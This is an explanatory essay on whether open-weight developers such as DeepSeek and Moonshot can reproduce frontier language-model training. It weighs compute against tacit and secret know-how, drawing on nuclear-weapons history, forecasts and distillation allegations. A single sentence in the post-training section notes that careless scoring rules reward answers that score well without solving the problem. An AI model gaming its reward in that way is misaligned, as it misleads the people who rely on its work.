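# Whether Open-Weight AI Developers Know How to Reproduce Frontier Training, and What That Means for the Spread of Capabilities

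## What it takes to train a frontier language model

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. It makes each prediction with a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process of finding good values for them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and they come from a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies sell access to their best models, which are called closed because the companies keep the weights, the data and most of the methods private. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. These models are called open-weight, even if the developer releases nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of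 the model saved partway through training).

The group of open-weight developers changes quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which listed the other open model families as Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. During 2025 two more Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, released large open-weight models named Kimi and GLM, and OpenAI also released some open weights. By late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and DeepSeek still makes some of them. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, works on a smaller scale and publishes fully open models named OLMo.

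How far open-weight developers could reproduce what the closed companies do depends on chips, money and know-how. Know-how here means everything a team has to know to carry out a training run well, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### The steps of a training run

To prepare for a training run, engineers gather web pages, books, computer code and other documents, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers could write down nearly everything about this step, including the sources, the filtering programs and their cut-off scores, and the ratio of code to prose, but they mostly choose not to publish it. DeepSeek published exact settings for the training itself but said little about the data.

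Data work requires judgement about what counts as good text. A filter that removes badly written pages may also remove the only discussions of some obscure software fault, and nobody notices until a model trained on the filtered data does worse. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, describes data as often the most valuable part of the work and among the least glamorous. Its author took part in Tülu 3, a 2024 Ai2 project that built a post-training recipe on top of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and guesses that curating data took most of the team's hours.

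Teams test ideas on small models first because trying every idea at full size would take too much compute. The Tülu 3 team ran about 80 per cent of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, where a run finished in under a day, and about 19 per cent on one with 70 billion. Only a handful of runs used the full 405 billion, each occupying 256 chips for several days. To predict how a large model will perform, researchers fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results at several smaller sizes and extend it. The curve is easy to write down, but it is harder to give instructions for judging which small-scale improvements will still help at full size. That judgment may be less difficult than it sounds, since Interconnects reports that post-training results now carry over to larger models very well, and that switching to a different starting model causes more trouble than scaling up.

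Pretraining comes next and usually takes the longest. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The software measures the error, works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce it, moves each parameter a small step that way, and repeats the process with another batch. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Steps that are too large can ruin the model, and steps that are too small waste computing time. Developers can fully specify a setting like this in a report. DeepSeek, for example, reported a peak learning rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and said it began lowering the rate after 10 trillion tokens.

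A design such as V3's can also go wrong in ways specific to it. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used for any one token. If the router sends most tokens to the same few sub-networks, the others learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. DeepSeek published a new method for keeping the load even. This method is an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique that can be described by one developer and used by another.

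The run itself is also hard to operate. Engineers split the model and the data across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a single faulty chip can hold up the rest. Sometimes the error suddenly jumps, and the team has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved checkpoint or change a setting, while still paying for the chips. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. Readers can copy V3's settings, but a report on a smooth run gives them little guidance on what to do when a run goes wrong. Pretraining teams also get little practice, since they make only a few large runs a year and every improvement has to be ready in time for one of them. Engineers call a big run a "yolo run" when the team commits to it without having tested every change, and Interconnects lists handling such runs among the skills that companies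 covet.

A pretrained model can continue text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, use tools and work through problems. Usually the developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces answers to a set of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm can be written on a page, but the developer still has to choose the tasks and scoring rules, and a careless rule rewards answers that score well without solving the problem. Long chains of reasoning also cause engineering problems, because generating them takes a lot of memory and exposes faults in the open-source tools.

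Developers evaluate their models throughout this process. The Tülu 3 team scored about 1,000 checkpoints over the project, several hundred of them from its own experimental runs. It targeted roughly ten evaluations, whereas frontier laboratories target hundreds, and Interconnects describes good practice at that larger scale as far from settled. Test scores are as explicit as any knowledge in the field, but developers must still judge how to trade a gain in mathematics against a loss in writing, when a benchmark has become misleading, and when to stop.

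Companies often give these steps to separate teams. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, sorts the people involved into camps for architecture, pretraining data, post-training, engineering and prompt design, but doubts that the work divides so neatly. A team might filter pretraining data to suit the behaviour that post-training will later try to bring out. If Raffel is right, some of the most useful know-how is held by people who understand more than one step, and is not recorded in any single team's documents.

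### What the arithmetic shows

One part of this skill leaves a trace in published numbers. Training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that a run uses, follows to a good approximation from a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For a mixture-of-experts model N is the number of active parameters, because the others do nothing for that token. For V3, then:

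C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give an answer eighteen times too large.

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, or about 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds (a GPU is the type of chip that does this work). Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds shows that each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, averaged over the whole run. The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which implies that pretraining took about 54 days. At the company's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining would cost $5.3 million.

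If a less practised team trains the same model on the same chips at half the speed, C stays the same because the formula has no term for skill. But the GPU-hours double to 5.3 million, the run takes 108 days, and the cost comes to $10.7 million for a model that is no better. Chips lose time when they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers can recover this time, which has the same effect as enlarging the cluster, by sending results while other calculations are running, dividing the model so that less data has to move, and using less precise numbers where the model can tolerate them.

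The $5.3 million figure has misled people. Including the later training stages, DeepSeek's total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million, and the company said this excludes its earlier research and test runs. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against treating the cost of a final run as the cost of a frontier model. For the question of know-how, the excluded experiments matter more than the dollar total because they are where a team learns what to put in the final run. A rival who starts with the finished recipe can skip some of them.

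Speed per chip measures only part of a team's skill. Two teams could both get 340 trillion operations a second out of an H800, but one could end up with a better model because it chose better data or a better design. That team has an advantage in compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Sociologists of science call this kind of judgement "tacit knowledge". The idea goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) traces Polanyi's interest to politics. He feared state planning of science, and if only working scientists have the essential skills, no ministry can take them over.

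The sociologist Harry Collins tested the idea empirically in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970, once the work was no longer secret. The device was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. It was also a good test case because it was easy to tell whether the laser worked. No laboratory built a working one from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one.

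A later case shows how long such a gap can last. For about twenty years, a Moscow group reported that its sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, rang far longer than any measured in the West. A Glasgow team finally got a result in the claimed range in June 1999, after exchanging visits with Moscow and spending long days in the lab with one of the Russian experimenters. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on during such visits. The first is details left out of publications because the hosts wanted to keep them secret or a journal had no room for them. The second is details that the expert does not realise need mentioning and the visitor does not know to ask about. The others are things that people can point at but not describe, habits that matter without the expert knowing it, and abilities, like speaking grammatically,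 that people use without knowing how they do it.

Concealed tricks, unlike the other items on that list, can spread through a single frank conversation or leaked file. For example, a closed company's recipe for mixing training data may be secret and valuable but still fit in a spreadsheet. Collins counts concealed tricks as tacit knowledge in a broad sense, but the term is more useful in a narrower sense, for know-how that is hard to convey in writing even when its owner is willing to share it.

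MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (also a chapter of MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*), argued that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, and that the world could therefore in part "uninvent" the bomb. Explicit knowledge is almost impossible to lose once widely copied, but skills decay when people stop practising them. If people stopped designing and producing bombs for about two generations, those with the skills would die without successors. Anyone who wanted a bomb after that would have the diagrams but would still have to reinvent much of the craft.

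MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the wartime history of Los Alamos and countries' attempts to copy an existing bomb, and interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on bomb design and given up. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet team a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but they still took four years to build one, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

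Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at the Los Alamos laboratory, has criticised the inference from failed copying to tacit knowledge. A slow or botched copy shows that the copiers lacked something, but not that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of this. The copiers may have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. The years they took also include building an industry to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The Livermore laboratory in California is the exception, since it could draw on American stocks of these materials and had access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, but Livermore had deliberately tried a different design, so the failures are weak evidence about copying.

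When engineers fail despite having ample information, the knowledge they lack is not necessarily tacit. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that Iranian engineers had ample information on building centrifuges but kept losing them until they found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. Traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Carrigan offers this as an example of the importance of tacit knowledge, but anyone could have written "wear fabric gloves" in a manual. The case looks more like Collins's mismatch, in which nobody thought the point worth mentioning.

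The interviews are stronger evidence than the copying because they concern what designers could and could not explain to their own juniors. However, many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that weapons design requires experience gained through testing supported their position. Still, colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit skill, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who had some reason to deny it. Dennis concludes, consistent with the record, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a weapons programme but causes more early failures, higher costs and delay. This barrier also weakens over time. The standard laboratory method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

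Training a language model has some of the features that made bomb design hard to write down. Weapons designers corrected their computer models against a limited number of expensive explosions, much as a pretraining team checks its forecasts against a few large runs. But a training program is already text, it behaves in nearly the same way for anyone with the right chips, and every run leaves a detailed log. In the British bomb, by contrast, the explosive castings shrank unevenly, and no written instructions could prevent it. A larger share of the know-how for training is therefore probably explicit, though often secret. The ambiguity that Sims objected to also applies here. When an open-weight developer falls short of a closed rival, the shortfall alone is not enough to tell whether the cause was fewer chips, an unpublished method or a lack of practised skill.

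### Matching an old frontier, matching a new one, moving it

"Can open-weight developers train frontier models?" can mean at least three things, and people who answer it differently often have different meanings in mind. A developer might be able to match last year's frontier, match today's, or advance the frontier by building a model more capable than any before it. The first two are reproduction, which means equalling an earlier model's abilities with one's own training run, by any method.

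Matching last year's frontier is the easiest, partly because some of the methods will have become public in the meantime and partly because the developer knows it can be done. A physicist who had struggled with helium-neon lasers told Collins that you would never believe the device could work if you didn't already know it could, and added, "Once you know it will go you can do it." The first atomic bombs had the same effect on later programmes. They proved that the effort would be worthwhile and showed which routes worked, so the Soviet team could safely concentrate on plutonium first.

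A developer trying to match today's frontier knows it can be done, because the rival's model is already available to use, but most of the rival's methods are still private. The developer must find its own way to the same abilities. Even a team with all the right skills can fail if it is too slow, because a model that arrives a year late matches only last year's frontier.

A developer pushing the frontier is trying ideas that no one has shown to work, so it has to spend resources on many that fail. Interconnects estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Tülu 3, for example, took more than twenty authors over four months, but two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach now that it exists. The tenfold ratio is one practitioner's rule of thumb, based on fairly small-scale post-training, and the ratio for pretraining may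 be higher or lower.

A developer can also add something new without advancing the frontier. DeepSeek's method for balancing the load among sub-networks was original, and other teams could adopt it whether or not V3 was the most capable model at the time. If four engineers repeat a published recipe on rented chips, they show that the recipe was complete enough for people with their training, but not that they could have devised it or could do without the next one.

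## The view that the know-how has spread and computing power is scarce

Many people who build or study language models think that open-weight developers already know how to train a frontier model and mainly lack chips. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Many teams in several countries now train strong models, including teams that started recently.
2. When a leading company shows that something is possible, other teams find their own way to it, usually within months.
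3. Most of these teams have far less computing power than the leaders, often by a factor of ten or more.
4. Better methods cannot make up for so large a deficit, because the leaders can use better methods too.
5. Therefore chips, more than know-how, decide who can compete at the frontier.

Anson Ho defends the whole argument in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and computing power. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) rely almost entirely on the second step in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries. They argue that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the only question is how long copying takes.

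### Evidence that the skill has spread

The best evidence that the know-how has spread comes from the newcomers. Nathan Lambert of the Interconnects newsletter wrote in November 2025 that some Chinese companies had begun training general models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many had come close to the best open-weight models in about six months (reposted in Willison 2025). He later toured the Chinese labs and reported in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects, May 2026) that Meituan, a delivery company, and Xiaomi, a consumer electronics company, were building their own general-purpose models. He also found that students made up a large share of the core contributors at every lab. If students can do central work on a strong language model, the skills are either quicker to learn than bomb design, which takes a five-year apprenticeship, or more fully written down.

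These teams did have help from the papers and weights that DeepSeek and others had published. They also caught up with other open-weight models, which is easier than catching up with closed frontier models.

Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, addressed the second step at a Beijing summit in January 2026. He said that pretraining is very hard, but that once someone has proved it doable, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months, according to a transcript translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon matched that time after Roger Bannister first achieved it.

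In one of Ho's examples, an academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. It scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team also used perhaps half the computing power, so it is unclear how much of the gap in accuracy came from details that DeepMind had not yet published. Another example is o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

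### Whether better methods can replace chips

By Ho's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. A lab with less compute can try to get more out of each chip, and Ho judges each way of doing so by whether it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. If one lab has ten times as much compute as another, a technique that triples both labs' compute efficiency leaves the leader with a tenfold advantage, while a technique that triples only the poorer lab's efficiency reduces that advantage to about 3.3 times.

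Ho considers three routes: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models. Scarcity gives a poorer lab a reason to invent. For example, DeepSeek devised ways to shrink a model's working memory and to do reinforcement learning with less compute. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in April 2026 that researchers short of compute "come up with extremely smart algorithms" (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). A leading lab may also avoid risky designs because a failed run costs it more.

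Ho still doubts that labs with less compute have an advantage in invention. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), save more compute in larger training runs. The leading labs also pay more, with a junior researcher earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these companies also had many of the best researchers, and Ho grants that the ideas themselves may not have needed much compute.

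*DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a closed meeting in January 2025 at which Chinese researchers and investors said that methods that save compute on a cluster of 2,000 chips may not work well on 10,000, where stability matters more. If so, a lab with many chips cannot simply adopt the methods of a lab with few, which is the kind of asymmetry Ho is looking for. But those methods would also become less useful to the smaller lab once it got more chips.

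Copying saves a lab the work of finding a method itself. Methods spread when researchers gossip, change employers and work backwards from public hints. But the leading labs can copy too, most easily from developers that publish their work. Ho adds that even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, by which time the rival would have moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu also still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not given them complete training methods.

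The participants in the closed meeting were more optimistic about copying. They estimated that a follower needs only a tenth of the pioneer's compute, which is similar to Interconnects' rule of thumb. If they are right, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could later match what the leader has already built, but would have no compute left to find the next advance. Their estimate is therefore compatible with Ho's claim, which is about competing at the frontier, although both tenfold figures are rough.

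Ho thinks the remaining route, training on the outputs of rivals' models, comes closest to passing his test. The poorer lab can learn from a stronger model that another lab paid for, while the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. He guesses, without much confidence, that this shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. The leaders can also withhold their best models, and a lab that wants a model with strong reasoning probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

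### Two forecasts for open-weight models

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. Each era begins when a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead. Other labs then work out how to replicate the advance and catch up. By the article's measure, open-weight developers have taken about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. If the pattern holds, open-weight models will keep returning to the frontier, and a closed company can stay ahead only by making the advances that start new eras.

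Ho expects no such narrowing soon. He thinks open-weight models have trailed by a roughly constant interval because the compute gap has not changed much. Over the next two or three years, he expects that export controls and slow chip production in China will probably keep that gap from shrinking much. It could grow, because American companies are building far larger data centres and can make more use of the best AI systems in their own research. He is less sure about the longer run. The future of open models also depends on which companies choose to release their weights. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. If a company with plenty of chips released its best weights, the gap between open and closed models would shrink at once, even if no one had learned to train a better model.

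Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first model of an era, but newer models come out in the meantime. In the current era OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average, so a rival that takes five months to match one of them is by then about three releases behind. Copying can therefore get faster while the lag behind the newest model stays the same. The forecasts do conflict if the compute gap widens, because Ho would then expect catching up to take longer, whereas it would take even less time if the halving trend continued.

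### What developers say limits them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). In December 2025, the company wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power ("fewer total training FLOPs"), and that it planned to scale up pretraining. It also wrote that the model was worse at complex tasks, and proposed to address this by refining both the underlying model and its post-training recipe. Missing know-how may therefore also have contributed to that second weakness.

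DeepSeek did scale up after V3. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the figure for V3. The company still judged that V4 trailed the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months. A training run of V4's size would take about 160 days on the cluster DeepSeek used for V3, at the same speed per chip.

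In an interview with Shao, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert recalled that one lab he came across on his tour had a pretraining run so long that its failure might have put the company out of business. American companies try to keep such runs to a few months, and he took the length as a sign of a small cluster. The lab evidently knew how to keep a large run going, so the case is better evidence of a chip shortage than of a lack of skill.

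Serving customers also uses chips. At the Beijing summit, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to deliver existing services. He estimated a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would lead the field in three to five years, and called that very optimistic.

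Several companies ran short of computing power to serve their models in 2026. In January Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level, according to *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet 雷达财经 (Radar Finance). In April DeepSeek warned that V4 would have limited throughput until Huawei shipped new chips at scale in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. On 19 July Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi subscribers, a suspension also covered in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026), because demand for its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model was close to overwhelming its cluster.

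These shortages do not show that the companies lacked the chips to train a good model, and Moonshot had evidently trained one that people wanted. But Lambert argues that serving capacity limits training indirectly, because a lab has little reason to train a model too large for it to serve and cannot fund its next model without many paying users. He told Shao that he expects the gap to grow for this reason.

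Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, told the January summit that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". Ho quotes a version of this remark while discussing the growing difference in compute. In ChinaTalk's transcript, Tang instead gave the reason that American models are mostly closed, so success among open models can make Chinese developers feel better about the gap than they should. His explanation fits the view that the leaders hold unpublished knowledge at least as well as it fits the view that chips are the obstacle.

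Yao named chip-making machines as one bottleneck but thought a shortage of people willing to take risky bets mattered more. He added that OpenAI had started earlier and that a research group needs time to build a shared understanding, which sounds much like tacit knowledge. Companies also have a motive to stress chips in public, since a chip shortage is less embarrassing than a lack of skill and gives them an argument against export controls.

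### What would count against this view

A company with ample chips and weak models would be evidence that know-how has not spread evenly. Meta had far more compute than DeepSeek, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. Lambert blames infighting among managers, which would mean that Meta failed more because it was badly organised than because it lacked know-how. Ho himself suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. These cases show that enormous compute is not enough to compete, though a lab may still need it.

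Ho's version would be hard to defend if a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute overtook them across a broad range of tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the nearest candidate. Cloutier and colleagues found that it could outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, though they still preferred Fable for their own work, and Moonshot said that K3 trailed the best closed models overall. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, also reported allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. K3 is a poor counterexample to Ho if Moonshot had more chips than outsiders assumed. If Moonshot relied heavily on rivals' models, extracting capabilities from them may work better than he guessed.

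The claim that no secret lasts would fail if rivals with enough chips could see what a new closed model does and still not match it for years. A longer catch-up time alone would not disprove the claim, because a growing chip shortage could cause the same delay. Even with equal compute, a lab could fall behind because it lacks the money to buy data, not because it is missing a secret. Lambert heard in China that the data for sale there was poor and that labs often built their own training tasks, while American companies reportedly spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such tasks.

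The most direct test would be to give a follower more chips and see whether it catches up. Moonshot may provide a rough version of this test. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relays a report that the company was looking for more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to train K4, a much larger model than K3. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents showing a deal to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips, though Moonshot disputes them (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be only 256 chips, too few to settle the question. But if Moonshot obtained enough chips to train on the leaders' scale and K4 still trailed by as much as K3 did, a lack of chips would no longer be enough to explain the gap.

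## The view that leading labs hold decisive unpublished knowledge

If a follower obtained enough chips and still trailed, the obvious explanation would be that the leading labs know something they have not published. People who take this view point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep their main training methods private, so judging the field by its public papers underrates the leaders. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was conceding his company's lack of openness about how its technology works.

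Strong open-weight models are consistent with this view. Matching an existing model is easier than creating it, and followers may be gaining ability by training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A developer could then stay close behind the leaders for years without being able to advance the frontier itself.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Until a couple of years earlier, he wrote, the labs had published everything that mattered, including the basic idea of training Transformers on internet text and refinements such as mixture-of-experts. Open models were therefore good, and companies differed mostly in how much money they had raised and how big their clusters were. But the leading labs had since stopped publishing, and nearly all progress on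 methods now happened inside them. He expected the labs to diverge, and in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* he predicted that open source "will have a much harder time competing".

He thought the labs would also soon run short of fresh internet text, which would limit the gains from a bigger cluster. They were working privately on ways around this "data wall", such as reinforcement learning, text written by models, and self-play, in which a system improves by practising against itself. A rival without these methods would face the same limit however many chips it had.

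Aschenbrenner forecast that within a few years such breakthroughs would "matter more than a 10x or 100x larger cluster". His reasoning starts from a trend in compute efficiency, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2. If one lab's methods are t years ahead of another's, each of its chips does the work of A chips at the other lab, where

A = 10^(0.5t)

A two-year lead gives A = 10, a four-year lead gives A = 100, and a six-month lead gives only A = 1.8. The forecast therefore depends on the leaders staying years ahead, which he expected American labs to do by default if they protected their secrets. He also expected gains from post-training and tools, which would raise these figures. For comparison, he guessed that export controls had raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold.

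Two years later, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written with a good deal of help from Claude, graded as wrong the prediction that open source would fade. It cited how close DeepSeek's V4 had come to the closed frontier at a much lower price. Read more narrowly, the prediction was that the very best models would stay closed, and so far they have. But Aschenbrenner's case for treating algorithms as state secrets needs the broader reading, in which rivals go without the ability for years.

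The data wall provided an early test of his argument. He had expected inventions like reinforcement learning for reasoning to set the leaders apart. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, but rivals had their own reasoning models within months.

However, he predicted that American labs would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and he expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. A small gap in 2026 cannot show whether the secrets were never worth much, rivals rediscovered them quickly, or they leaked as he feared.

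### Secret knowledge and tacit knowledge

Aschenbrenner's complaint about security shows what kind of knowledge he meant. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, and that a spy could learn them by going to a San Francisco party or looking through the office windows. He quoted an indictment alleging that a Google employee had copied source code into a note-taking app and exported it as PDF files. He also compared the labs to trading firms, where insiders had told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to erase a firm's advantage.

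Knowledge that can pass through a window is secret, but it isn't tacit, because its owners could write it down if they chose to. Either quality can occur without the other:

| | Easy to write down | Hard to write down |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared openly** | The learning rate DeepSeek used for V3 | Judging whether a sudden jump in error will pass by itself |
| **Kept secret** | The mix of training data behind a closed model | A closed lab's sense of which of its unpublished methods will still work at full size |

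Aschenbrenner's historical example, like the data mix, concerns knowledge that can be written down. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and, at Leo Szilard's urging, did not publish the result. In early 1941 Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong in Germany, and the German project turned from graphite to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb. Whether or not he is right, one line in a journal could have corrected the mistake. The Glasgow sapphire team had the opposite problem, because its Moscow hosts were willing to share what they knew but a written account was not enough.

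A lab can protect a secret by vetting staff, limiting who sees it and securing its computers. That protection can fail all at once, because a single copied file may contain the whole method and nobody can take it back. It also lasts only until someone else has the same idea. These measures do less to protect tacit knowledge, which a thief cannot copy from a server. Tacit knowledge spreads when experienced people change jobs or work alongside newcomers, and when a team gets enough chips to practise. A government that wanted to slow its spread would have to consider hiring, collaboration and access to computing power, and could expect to delay the spread more than prevent it.

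American policy debate often fails to distinguish algorithms from tacit knowledge. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China may want to steal "the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training", along with model weights and chips. An intruder could steal an algorithm overnight, but China would probably have to hire people to get their tacit knowledge. Hiring can transfer both, which is one reason Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab might offer an American researcher $100 million.

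He acknowledged that some knowledge spreads less easily. He wrote that perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key implementation details of a breakthrough, while more know the general idea. An idea overheard at a party may save a rival months of searching, but the rival probably needs a document or a defector to get the details, and its engineers still have to make them work.

Aschenbrenner's view is consistent as long as it concerns secrets. Trading firms keep secrets that could be explained in an hour, because their employees have good reasons to keep quiet. But a leaked training method is of little use to someone who cannot train a model, and it would do less harm if training a model took as much craft as building a bomb. Anyone who fears such leaks must therefore think the rival teams are already skilled. On that point Aschenbrenner agrees with the people who say the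 know-how has spread, but he disagrees with them about how much the missing secrets are worth and how long the leaders can keep them.

### Borrowed ability

A follower can also gain capabilities without learning the leader's methods. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, lists industrial espionage and "adversarial distillation" as separate routes for China. Unlike espionage, which obtains the methods themselves, distillation trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. This improves the developer's model but may not teach its engineers how to make the next one.

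Two committees of the US House of Representatives have made this claim in an official finding. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), released with the Homeland Security Committee on 20 November, followed a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. The chairmen's foreword, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee, cites federal investigations as showing that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

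Outsiders can't easily weigh the finding. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees relied on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The three companies that gave them documents, Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding firm Anysphere, use Chinese models and were poorly placed to know how those models were trained. The committees also consulted American frontier developers, who can see suspicious traffic on their own systems but compete with the companies they accuse. In one such accusation, reported by The Decoder, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Effort on that scale suggests the exchanges were useful, but it doesn't show how much worse the resulting models would have been without them.

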